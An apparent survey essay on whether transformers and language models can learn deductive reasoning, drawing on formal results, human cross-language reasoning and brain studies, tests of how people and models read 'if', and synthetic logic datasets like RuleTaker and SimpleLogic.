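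A machine with one bit of memory can check whether "every object is blue" is true of any finite string of objects. It has two states, starting in "yes" and moving permanently to "no" at the first object that is not blue. When the string ends, it reports its state. The machine never finishes an infinite string, but neither does a person, and we do not conclude from this that people fail to understand "every".

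The existence of such a machine does not show that a transformer will learn to imitate it. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on a task of the same form, deciding whether every digit in a string is 1, using strings of 8 to 32 digits. The best networks scored above 90 per cent, after a correction for guessing, at every tested length up to 256. Large pretrained models also passed at 128 digits, the longest length they were tested on, without writing out any reasoning. They might still fail at some much greater length, but any limit is well beyond the length of the training examples.

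Asher and colleagues did find real failures. They tested whether RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, could tell if everything was blue in small worlds. It answered correctly for all nine worlds where everything was blue. When one object was a different colour, it answered correctly for four of the eight worlds with two to four objects, and for none of the 45 with five to ten. In January 2023, they found that ChatGPT wrongly classified the argument "If p then q. q, therefore p" as valid and as modus ponens. They describe their ChatGPT examples as anecdotal, and these models are now very old. A theorem about infinite strings is also unlikely to explain a mistake about five objects.

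### A prior that prevents generalisation

Proposition 4 holds whatever the probability of long strings. Suppose a learner has seen every string of up to five objects, each correctly labelled "yes" or "no". There are 64 strings of six objects, so there are 2⁶⁴ ways to label them. If the labels of longer strings are independent of those of shorter ones, all these labellings are still equally likely. Any particular six-object string is labelled "yes" in half of them, so the learner can only guess.

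This applies to any learner. A child with this prior who had correctly judged "every toy is red" for up to twenty toys would have no basis for judging it for twenty-one. This is a probabilistic version of Kripke's sceptical problem, with as much weight on quus as on plus. Children do generalise, so they must start with some preference among rules.

Transformers have such a preference too. They use the same weights at every position in a text, so training that changes how a network processes short strings also changes how it processes long ones. Even if an untrained network gives every next word roughly the same probability, training may still be more likely to produce some rules than others. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their claims hold under other assumptions about learning, and that they did not examine ways of restricting the hypotheses. I don't expect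 Proposition 4 to hold under a realistic restriction, because its proof requires every extension of the short cases to be equally likely.

### Recovering entailment from text

By contrast, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that if speakers follow certain principles, anyone who knew the exact probability of every text could work out which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible world where the first is true.

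In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Sentence x then entails sentence y exactly when a speaker who has just said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. Suppose half the speakers live where it rained and the ground is wet, and the other half live where it didn't rain but someone hosed the ground. The only available sentences are "It rained" and "The ground is wet", and each speaker speaks twice.

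| Text | Where it rained | Where someone used a hose | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rained. It rained. | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| It rained. The ground is wet. | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| The ground is wet. The ground is wet. | 1/4 | 1 | 5/8 |
| The ground is wet. It rained. | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |

After "It rained", the sentence "The ground is wet" is as common as a repetition of "It rained", so rain entails wet ground in these worlds. After "The ground is wet", repetition is five times as common as "It rained", so wet ground does not entail rain. The difference comes from the speakers with the hose, whose ground is wet without rain, and who are therefore also the counterexample to affirming the consequent. A text can therefore contain evidence about what follows from what, even if nobody in it states a rule of logic.

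Real speakers do not pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues prove a similar result for speakers who balance being informative against being brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice thought people do. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop).

The idea is that if x entails y, adding y after x is as redundant as saying y twice. However, this model of a speaker leaves out many of the reasons people repeat themselves, such as emphasis.

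The test also needs a lot of data. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. For ten-word sentences, the figure is 10¹⁷. A language model would have to estimate the probabilities of texts it had never seen, and Merrill and colleagues doubted that the models of 2022 did this accurately enough. The theorem describes the information in an ideal distribution of text but does not establish how much of it a model learns in training.

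### An argument from syllogisms

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, defend a conclusion much like that of Asher and colleagues, using arguments and experiments but no formal theorem. They define a system as reaching the "symbolic level" if it recognises every valid syllogism and constructs a counterexample to every invalid one, even on unfamiliar inputs. There are 256 classical forms of syllogism, of which 24 are valid. They accept that a neural network can meet this standard if its designers build in a procedure for constructing diagrams, but they claim that learning from data can't produce a network that meets it.

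One of their arguments concerns the text "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, … A are C". Both "all" and "some" correctly fill the gap if, as Aristotle assumed, there are some As. Transformers use a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a model cannot give both words a probability of 1. They again confuse continuing a text with judging an argument. If we ask separately whether each conclusion follows, the model can answer "yes" both times with a probability close to 1.

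Their other argument is better. A network trained to go directly from premises to conclusions has to both interpret its input and reason from it. Good interpretation often involves filling in missing parts, as when we recognise a half-hidden cup, but a valid inference must not add anything to the premises. Training on the final answer alone does not separate these processes, which would help explain why models accept believable conclusions more often. But people also have to interpret sentences before reasoning from them, and they sometimes do so without adding premises, so the conflict makes errors likely but not inevitable.

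Most of Dong and colleagues' experiments used Euler Net, a network that receives premises as pictures of overlapping circles. After 80,000 training examples, it scored 99.8 per cent on a standard test, but it scored 56 per cent when they placed and sized the circles at random. They generated new training examples from its mistakes, and after nineteen rounds it reached 97.8 per cent. On syllogisms made from dictionary categories, the improved network averaged 76 per cent, with perfect scores on 8 of the 24 valid forms. The drop to 56 per cent is good evidence that the original network relied on a shortcut. The recovery to 97.8 per cent is harder to reconcile with their thesis, since more varied data removed most of the error, and a finite number of rounds can't show what happens in the limit.

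Dong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on all 256 forms, using ordinary words, compound words, single letters and long random strings as terms. Its decisions were 98 to 100 per cent correct, but in each version 15 to 25 of the correct decisions came with a wrong explanation, including 25 in the version where every decision was correct. They argue that training can't correct this because learning stops once accuracy reaches 100 per cent. But a model can keep learning after all its answers are right, because the penalty in pre-training keeps falling as the right word becomes more probable. Developers can also reward good explanations. The faulty explanations are still a reason not to treat a perfect score as proof of sound reasoning.

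### What transformers can express and what training finds

A task is expressible if some setting of a network's weights would solve it at every length. It is learnable if training actually finds such a setting. Most theorems about transformers concern expressibility, and Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with what networks learned in practice. Four of their tasks have close relatives in logic:

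| Task | Can a transformer express it in one pass? | Did small networks learn it? | Did they succeed on longer strings? | Did large pretrained models succeed without written reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is every digit 1? | All seven theories predict yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are most digits 1? | Theories disagree | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | Theories disagree | No | No | No |
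| Does a path lead from one point to another? | No, on standard conjectures | No | No | No |

The odd-or-even task, called Parity, matters for negation because in classical logic a stack of negations cancels out only if their number is even. For example, "it is not the case that it is not the case that it rained" means that it rained. Under some of the theories, Parity is expressible. But with strings of only eight digits and 65,536 training examples, the networks' accuracy on their own training examples was between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent. Altabaa and colleagues suspect this is because, as Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin have argued, changing any one digit reverses the answer, so even a small change to a correct set of weights ruins it, and training has trouble finding such a set. Similarly, researchers could construct working weights for SimpleLogic, a collection of generated logic problems,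 but ordinary training did not find such weights.

The path task resembles reasoning from a set of conditionals, where "if A then Z" follows from statements such as "if A then B" and "if B then C" exactly when a path leads from A to Z. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces a word. If it writes a chain of thought, each word becomes input for another pass through the layers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reviews proofs that this allows a transformer to solve inherently serial problems and, in an idealised setting, to carry out any computation. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks that Altabaa and colleagues set, up to the longest inputs.

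A model that can write intermediate steps does not necessarily learn useful ones. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained transformers from scratch with and without worked steps. The steps allowed the networks to solve a sequential task they could not otherwise solve, but the written steps and final answers agreed only after prolonged training. These networks had worked steps to copy, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often checks only the final answer, so it is less obvious why this method should produce any steps at all.

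### Learning the steps from final answers alone

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that under certain conditions, a transformer can learn to reason when it is rewarded only for its final answer. Their task uses two separate chains, such as A→B→C→D and P→Q→R→S. The model receives all the links in a jumbled order, along with a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains it. If the starting point is A, the answer is D. The model may write any number of intermediate points, and it stops when it writes the end of either chain. It gets a reward of 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one.

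If standard conjectures hold, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every version of this task in one step. With intermediate steps, one layer is enough. But a transformer can earn the reward without using a sensible method. Ran-Milo and colleagues also constructed one that mostly walks backwards along the right chain and can wander for arbitrarily long, yet almost always earns full reward.

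Their main theorem shows which method the model learns. It applies when each chain has n points and a fixed share c of the training examples start within a few steps of the end. After a training time of at most order n²/(cε²), every step the model writes moves one link forward with probability at least 1 − ε, wherever it starts. The proof also requires the remaining examples to be much harder, with none of intermediate difficulty, although experiments succeeded without this condition. A companion theorem shows that if every training example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes, even over a training time that grows exponentially with n.

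Easy examples matter because an untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward doesn't depend on whether its earlier steps were good. If one step in ten is a jump, a model that starts two steps from the end reaches it without jumping 81 per cent of the time. A model that starts fifty steps away does so only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so chance determines nearly all its rewards.

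Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on chains of 12 points, with starting points at most four steps from the end. They then tested it on starting points up to eleven steps from the end. It solved every test example by following the links one at a time. A shortcut that worked only for up to four steps would have failed, so this is strong evidence that the model learned a general procedure. However, the experiment did not test longer chains or new names, because every chain in training and testing had 12 points, with names from the same fixed list.

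The theorem covers only a simplified one-layer transformer that already has a slight bias toward moving forward. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of equations in which each variable is 0 or 1 and depends on others. The hardest problems required a chain of 14 dependencies.

| Training problems | Score on the hardest problems |
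|---|---|
| Only the hardest | 52.9% |
| All levels of difficulty | 96.2% |
| Up to 9 dependencies | 91.6% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the model learned almost nothing from the hardest problems alone. It did far better after training on problems that were all easier than the test. Training on a mixture of three hard levels also gave 52.9 per cent, while an equally varied mixture that included easier problems gave 96.8 per cent, so variety does not explain the difference. Training on very easy problems alone also failed.

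These results contradict the general claim that a system trained on data can't learn a procedure that extends beyond its training examples. But the training used rewards on generated problems, and the model had already learned from ordinary text. The chains contain no words, so nothing in the theorem distinguishes English from Chinese. But if ordinary text must similarly supply easy inferences, a language with little written material might supply too few, unless the model can use what it learned from another language.

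## How human reasoning varies with language

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. If Chinese and English speakers drew different conclusions from the same premises, their texts would contain different patterns of inference, and a model that learned from both might reason differently in each language. Whorf's thesis that grammar shapes reasoning predicts such differences. If people everywhere reason alike, texts in all languages will contain the same patterns of inference, possibly including the same mistakes.

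### The same deduction problems in Chinese and English

Psychologists have two main theories of how people make deductions. According to mental logic theory, people apply inference schemas, which are simple rules such as modus ponens. According to mental model theory, they imagine situations in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion is true there too. Both theories imply that people reason the same way whatever language they speak. But the psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues argued in 2001 that Westerners tend to think analytically and East Asians holistically.

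Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2005), in *Empirical Justifications for the Universalness of the Mental Logic and Mental Models*, translated two sets of English experiments into Chinese and repeated them in Guangzhou. The first set tested mental logic with problems about children and beads. In one problem, all the children found red beads, every red bead was round or square, the round ones were plastic and the square ones were wooden. Participants had to say whether all the girls found plastic or wooden beads (they did), and then rate the problem's difficulty on a seven-point scale. The researchers used these ratings to estimate a weight for each of ten schemas, meaning how much difficulty one step of that kind adds. Five of the ten were:

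| Inference | English weight | Chinese weight |
|---|---|---|
| The boys found no square beads. So they found no square metal beads. | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| The boys got round beads and the girls played with them. So the boys got round beads. | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Every boy found metal or wooden beads. So the boys without metal beads got wooden ones. | 0.90 | 1.34 |
| No beads are both red and square. So the square beads are not red. | 1.46 | 1.78 |
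| All the beads are green or blue. Green ones are plastic and blue ones metal. So all are plastic or metal. | 1.50 | 1.98 |

All ten weights were higher in Chinese, but the same three schemas were the hardest in both languages, and the correlation between the two sets of weights was above 0.90. This is better evidence than a correlation between whole problems, because problems with more steps would be harder in any language. However, all ten schemas are valid, and participants answered 97 per cent of the English problems and 93 per cent of the Chinese ones correctly. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the two groups make the same mistakes.

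The second set of experiments was about mistakes. Mental model theory predicts that people will think about what would be true in a situation and neglect what would be false. Suppose a box contains metal beads and blue beads, and only one of these statements is true:

- Some of the metal beads are not blue.
- Some of the blue beads are not metal.

Most English speakers wrongly said it was possible that no metal beads were blue. If none were, both statements in the problem would be true, but the problem says that only one is. On problems of this form, 25 per cent of English speakers were right in one experiment and 19 per cent in another, compared with 60 per cent of people answering in Chinese in each experiment.

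Each experiment had ten problems for which the theory predicted an illusion of this kind and ten control problems for which it did not. In the two experiments, English speakers averaged 54 and 55 per cent correct on the illusions, and 90 and 93 per cent on the controls. Chinese speakers averaged 52 and 49 per cent on the illusions, and 80 per cent on the controls both times. Both groups did much worse on the predicted illusions, but the problem-by-problem correlation between the languages was only 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.59 in the second. When the tempting wrong answer was "yes", English speakers usually gave it, while Chinese speakers were right about half the time, as they would have been by guessing.

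Yang and colleagues conclude that speakers of both languages probably have the same mental mechanisms available. Their evidence is good for simple valid steps but weaker for illusions. The Chinese speakers may have been less prone to some of the illusions, or the translated problems may have confused them.

### The dispute over Chinese counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a conditional about something that did not happen, such as "If it had rained, the ground would have been wet". The English verb forms suggest that it did not rain. A Chinese speaker can use a sentence with 如果 ("if") whether or not it rained, and leave the listener to infer which from context.

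In 1981 the psychologist Alfred Bloom argued that this difference affects thought, after asking Chinese and English speakers to interpret a counterfactual story. According to *On the linguistic shaping of thought* (2008), a later reply to Bloom, he claimed that Chinese speakers do not develop the mental schema that English speakers have for counterfactuals, and so process them "less naturally". In *Chinese and English counterfactuals* (1983), Au repeated Bloom's work in a series of studies and found no evidence that language had shaped thought.

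*Language and counterfactual reasoning in Chinese, English and ChineseL1-EnglishL2 reasoners* (Bassetti, 2021) reports that other attempts to replicate Bloom's result also failed, and that researchers rejected his proposal after about a decade of criticism. Bassetti adds that the work of both Bloom and his critics had serious flaws in theory and method.

A narrower difference may be real. Gentner and Yeh (2005), in *Reasoning Counterfactually in Chinese*, tested English and Chinese speakers on two kinds of counterfactual sentence. The English speakers were more accurate only when readers needed specific information from the context to notice that a sentence was counterfactual. This suggests that the Chinese speakers sometimes missed a counterfactual but reasoned just as well once they had recognised one, a human example of the misreading hypothesis.

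### Whether deduction uses the brain's language areas

If people carried out deductions in their native language, its grammar could affect every step, but it would have less influence if they used the language only to read the premises. Neuroscientists have tried to distinguish these possibilities by checking whether the brain areas that process language also carry out deductions.

Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009), in *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, scanned fifteen people while they judged two sorts of argument. In logic arguments, the conclusion depended on words such as "if", "or" and "not":

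- If both X and Z then not Y. So if Y then either not X or not Z.

In linguistic arguments, it depended on who did what to whom:

- It was X that Y saw Z take. So Z was seen by Y taking X.

At other times the participants judged only whether the sentences were grammatical. The researchers subtracted the brain activity in this grammar task, hoping to remove the activity caused by reading. Linguistic inference produced extra activity in language areas, including Broca's and Wernicke's. Logical inference produced extra activity in two areas towards the front of the brain, but not in the language areas. Participants also found the logic arguments harder, getting 75 per cent right compared with 90 per cent of the linguistic ones, so an easy task does not explain the lack of extra activity in language areas.

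Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* that linguistic tasks like this one also engage brain areas that respond to mental effort in general. They therefore located each participant's language areas separately, by comparing brain activity while the participant read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. Then 23 people judged easy arguments based on modus ponens and harder ones based on modus tollens, the valid pattern "if P then Q; not Q; so not P". If the language areas carried out the deduction, the harder arguments should have made them more active. The estimated difference was −0.04, practically zero, compared with a difference of 1.55 between sentences and made-up words. The result was similar when the arguments contained nonsense words ("If the tep is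 ag").

The language areas were nevertheless about as active during both kinds of argument as when people read ordinary sentences. Kean and colleagues reasonably attribute this to reading, but their comparison can't rule out that these areas also do some part of the inference that is equally demanding in both kinds of argument. An earlier imaging study by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues found activity in part of Broca's area at the moment of inference.

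Brain scans show only which areas are active during a task, not whether the task needs them. Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, used magnetic pulses to temporarily suppress part of Broca's area in fifteen people. This significantly reduced their performance on linguistic arguments but not on logic arguments. Suppressing one of the frontal areas associated with deduction tended to have the opposite effect, but the drop in logical performance was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that deduction does not need this part of Broca's area than that it needs the frontal area.

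Kean and colleagues also tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Both had great difficulty working out who did what in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". When asked to discover rules that turned one list of numbers into another, one man found 19 of 25 and the other 39 of 40, about as well as people without brain damage. Both scored well above the average for their age on a test of completing patterns of shapes.

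These men reason well without much grammar, but neither task was a pure test of deduction. In the scans, discovering rules and solving shape puzzles engaged a general network for demanding tasks, whereas judging modus ponens and modus tollens engaged different areas. The patients' success therefore does not directly show that they could judge a deductive argument. Other research, including *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, links worse language in aphasia to worse reasoning. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas with different functions, so the two impairments can occur together even if reasoning does not use language.

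People can also make deductions without being given any sentences. *Seeing inferences* reports that the brain network people used to draw simple conclusions from watching visual scenes closely resembled the one for verbal reasoning. To explain this, it proposes that people convert both scenes and sentences into logical forms, then apply the same rules to them.

Together, these findings make it likely that adults use their language areas to read an argument and other areas to work out what follows. This is close to the hypothesis of an invariant rule. But Kean and colleagues leave open whether people need language to learn to reason. The separation in the brain is also not evidence of one in language models, although Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) looked for a similar separation in two models in *Logical subspace in LLMs*.

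### What people mean by "if"

Even if everyone applies the same rules, their conclusions depend on how they interpret the premises. Two common uses of "if" differ from the material conditional.

Suppose someone tells you, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you 50 dollars." Read as a material conditional, this promise allows you to get the money without mowing, perhaps for cooking dinner. Most people hear it as "if and only if", an interpretation called conditional perfection. A common explanation is that we expect speakers to mention every relevant condition. If cooking dinner also earned 50 dollars, a helpful speaker would have said so.

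Suppose someone says, "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven." The pizza is there whether or not the listener is hungry, and the "if" part only indicates when this might be of interest. Linguists call such sentences biscuit conditionals, after an example about biscuits by the philosopher J. L. Austin. The listener concludes that there is pizza in the oven, even though the material conditional guarantees this only if the listener is hungry.

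| Reading of "if P then Q" | What follows when P is false |
|---|---|
| Material conditional | Nothing about Q |
| Perfected ("if and only if") | Q is false |
| Biscuit | Q is true |

The words "if" and "then" do not determine which reading a speaker intends. We read "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" and "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" differently because we know that mowing a lawn can earn money and that being hungry does not cause pizza to be in the oven. A listener who takes "if" in the lawn sentence to mean "if and only if", and concludes from an unmown lawn that nobody was paid, is reasoning validly from that reading. A logic teacher who insists on the material conditional will call the same inference the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

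### An experiment with 313 people and 25 models

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how people and models interpret these sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. After exclusions, they had 76 to 81 native speakers of each language. In October and November 2025, they gave 25 language models the same problems in all four languages.

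Each problem had a short context, an irrelevant sentence and a conditional. In one, the lawn has not been mowed, the flowers need watering, and Mary said that Paul would get 50 euros if he mowed the lawn. The question was whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got the money. In another, John is not hungry, there is pasta in the fridge, and Mary says that if John is hungry there is pizza in the oven. The question was whether there is pizza in the oven. Morosi and colleagues counted "no" as correct for the lawn problem and "yes" for the pizza problem. In control problems, the "if" part was true and the context settled the "then" part, so the right answer did not depend on how someone interpreted the conditional.

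People perfected sentences like the one about the lawn more than 88 per cent of the time, but gave the biscuit reading to sentences like the one about pizza only 57 per cent of the time. These rates were similar across the four languages and close to the 82 and 58 per cent that Ebru Evcen and David Barner had found in English. The biscuit reading is therefore much less automatic than linguists' examples suggest.

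The models did about as well as people on the control problems but much worse on the critical ones. Most of them kept to one reading for both kinds of sentence:

- Twelve followed the truth table of the material conditional. They included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- Eight read every "if" as "if and only if". They included Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 Fast.
- Five did neither consistently. One of these, Falcon 7B, tended to say yes to everything.

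Morosi and colleagues attribute the models' behaviour to a "Decontextualization Bias", a tendency to follow the literal meaning rather than what the context suggests. This fits the twelve models that followed the truth table, but it fits the other eight less well, because their "if and only if" reading goes beyond the literal meaning. Neither group changed its reading to suit the sentence, though people often did. The researchers found no general advantage for models trained to reason, for open or closed models, or for either of two network designs.

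The language of the problem made little difference. The models' average accuracy ranged from 63.9 per cent in English to 65.2 per cent in Catalan, and adding language to the statistical analysis of their answers did not improve its fit. Individual models showed some small differences between languages. Some models replied in English or Spanish when the problem was in another language, especially Catalan. If they were in effect using English throughout, we would expect their answers to agree across languages.

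English, Catalan, Italian and Spanish are all Indo-European languages, and the last three are closely related. Their speakers share the two conventions about "if", so a model could give the same answers in all four languages by following either a logical rule or a convention. The eight models that always treated "if" as "if and only if" were consistent across languages but did not follow the material conditional. Chinese, or a language with little written text, would have been a harder test. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

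### When the logically correct answer loses marks

In the critical problems, the "if" part is false. Under the material conditional, nothing follows about Paul's money or the pizza, so the correct answer to both questions is that we cannot tell. Morosi and colleagues counted this answer as wrong. They scored agreement with a particular human reading, so a low score does not mean a model reasoned badly.

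Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11 per cent on sentences like the one about the lawn and 3 per cent on those like the one about pizza. Morosi and colleagues say they recorded people's answers as true, false or undetermined, but models' answers only as true or false. If Gemini had been answering true or false, these scores would mean that it usually said Paul had been paid for a lawn he did not mow, and that there was no pizza in the oven. It is much more likely that it usually said the information was insufficient, and that the researchers gave this answer no marks. Llama 3.3 scored 97 per cent on the lawn sentences and 17 per cent on the pizza sentences. Its lawn score was high because its fixed reading happened to be the one the researchers wanted.

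The experiment supports its main claim that most of these models do not switch between readings as people do. Whether they should switch depends on the task. A user probably wants the perfected reading when asking an assistant about a promise, but does not want it when checking a proof.

### Human text as a mixture of logic and convention

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it follows logically. Suppose a large body of text contains many promises like the one about the lawn, each followed by a statement that nobody mowed it. In 88 per cent of cases the writer concludes that there was no payment, and in the other 12 per cent that we cannot tell. If the penalty is −log p, a model minimizes its average penalty, at about 0.37, by giving these continuations probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A model that followed the material conditional and gave "we cannot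 tell" a probability of 0.99 would have an average penalty of about 4. Pre-training on this text would push the model away from the answer that a logic textbook requires.

That model could still be logical. It might have learned, correctly, that these writers use "if" to mean "if and only if" when they make promises. Merrill and colleagues' theorem about extracting entailments from text similarly implies that the entailments depend on what writers mean by their sentences. If every writer always used "if" to mean "if and only if", a model could learn from their text to affirm the consequent, and the inference would be valid given what the writers meant.

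In the bead illusion, by contrast, at least three-quarters of English speakers thought it was possible that no metal beads are blue when only one of the two statements is true, although no ordinary reading of "some" allows this. People also make a logical error when they accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. A model that learned to predict these answers would match its training text but draw incorrect conclusions.

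Ordinary text therefore contains valid inferences, conventions about meaning and mistakes, and training penalizes bad predictions of all three in the same way. Twelve of the models in the experiment still followed the truth table where most people did not, so the finished models do not simply copy the majority. But their developers had also trained them on mathematics, code or worked reasoning to varying degrees, and we cannot tell from their answers which part of the training was responsible. To find out what a network can learn about logic, researchers need training problems in which they control what "if" means and know that every answer is correct.

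## Models trained on generated logic problems

A short computer program can generate hundreds of thousands of logic problems. It picks facts and rules at random, uses a standard algorithm to work out what follows from them, and prints each problem in simple English with the right answer. Researchers who train a network on these problems know which problems were in the training data, what "if" meant in them, and that every answer was correct. If they start from an untrained network, they know everything it has been trained on. For an out-of-distribution test, they can generate new problems in a different way without changing the logic.

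### RuleTaker

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, reported an early success. One of their problems includes the statements that Bob is big, that big people are rough and that all rough people are green, and the task is to decide whether Bob is green. The proof takes two steps, so the problem has a depth of two. The researchers counted any statement that did not follow from the text as false. Under this convention a lone "if" works like "if and only if", so when the text says only "if it rained, the ground is wet", the correct answer is that the ground is not wet. This differs from classical logic, but the researchers applied it consistently.

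They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, the 2019 model that Asher and colleagues tested on "every", and called the results RuleTakers. On new problems no deeper than those in training, accuracy was above 99 per cent. On deeper problems it depended on how deep the training had gone:

| Deepest training problems | Accuracy at 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps (looking up stated facts) | 34.3% | 20.4% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
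| 2 steps | 98.8% | 71.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| 3 steps | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

The network trained only to look up facts scored below chance on the deeper problems, because it had learned to call any statement false unless it appeared in the text, and the answer to most of these problems was "true". The network trained on problems of up to three reasoning steps was almost as accurate on problems that needed five.

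Clark and colleagues also deleted sentences from problems that the network had answered correctly. When they removed a sentence that the proof needed, the conclusion no longer followed and the network should have switched from "true" to "false", but it did so only 81 per cent of the time. The researchers claimed only that the network reproduced the answers of a formal reasoner, and left open whether it was reasoning.

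### The SimpleLogic paradox

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, designed SimpleLogic, an even simpler set of problems, to find out what such scores mean. Each problem is about one person, Alice, and uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150. The rules have one to three conditions, as in "If smart and cautious, sad". There is no negation, the adjectives' meanings don't affect the answers, and no problem is deeper than six steps.

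The researchers used BERT, a 2018 Google model that labels text but does not generate it. They first proved that BERT has the capacity to solve SimpleLogic problems. Every such problem can be solved by forward chaining, a method that starts with the stated facts, applies each rule whose conditions are all established, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. The researchers worked out weights with which BERT's first layer parses the text and each later layer carries out one round. With n layers, this network solves every problem of up to n − 2 steps, so the twelve-layer version can handle ten. The researchers built this network, and it scored 100 per cent.

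The researchers then trained an ordinary BERT on problems they generated by two methods. In the "rules first" method, they picked facts and rules at random and computed what followed. In the "answers first" method, they chose at random which adjectives were true of Alice, then generated facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but produces some kinds more often than others. They generated 560,000 problems with each method and kept some for testing.

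| Training recipe | Test recipe | Accuracy at 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Depth alone can't explain these failures, since the same network scored 95.5 per cent on six-step problems from one recipe and 57.3 per cent on six-step problems from the other. Training on both recipes didn't solve the problem. The network trained this way scored 95.6 per cent on six-step problems from the mixture, but 55.2 per cent after the researchers adjusted the answers-first recipe so that conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs.

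### How counting rules predicts the answer

One shortcut that Zhang and colleagues identified is guessing the answer from the number of rules in a problem, which works because a conclusion is more likely to follow when there are more rules. For example, suppose Alice is happy, and the only other adjectives are "kind" and "tired". Six rules with one condition are possible, such as "if happy, kind" and "if tired, happy". A program picks some of the six at random and asks whether it follows that Alice is tired. It does if the program picked "if happy, tired", or both "if happy, kind" and "if kind, tired".

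| Rules picked | Possible selections | Selections from which "tired" follows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

If each number of rules is equally common, a network that answers "yes" when a problem has three or more rules and "no" otherwise will be right 79 per cent of the time without reading any of them. The number of rules correlates with the answer because adding a rule can create new proofs but never invalidates existing ones, so longer lists of rules tend to prove more, however they are generated.

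In the rules-first problems, the right answer was "true" for 49.9 per cent of problems with 38 rules and 92.7 per cent of those with 80. To test whether BERT exploited this, the researchers discarded surplus problems until the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. The network trained on the original problems scored 95.5 per cent on original six-step problems and 88.3 per cent on balanced ones. Training on balanced problems instead raised accuracy on six-step answers-first problems from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent. Reliance on the number of rules therefore explains part of the failure on answers-first problems, but most of the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of problem remained.

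Other shortcuts are harder to remove because they combine with one another. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length, 99.1 per cent of the answers were "true". A balanced set could keep only 18 of every 1,000 such problems, 9 "true" and 9 "false", so the program would have to generate about 56 problems for every one it kept. Many more combinations would also need balancing.

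Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. Their evidence is strong for deep problems but less clear for shallow ones, because the network trained on rules-first problems scored above 99 per cent on answers-first problems of up to two steps. It may have chained a step or two correctly and estimated the rest. The network trained on answers-first problems showed no sign of doing even this, as its accuracy dropped to 53 per cent at two steps in the reverse test.

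### Changing one word of a rule

Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022), in *ROBUSTLR*, tested whether networks trained on deduction respond correctly to small changes in the logic. In one problem, Charlie is tall, Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, and the question is whether Erin is kind. The answer is "true". It stays "true" if the condition is changed to "tall or round", but becomes "unknown" if the condition is "tall and round".

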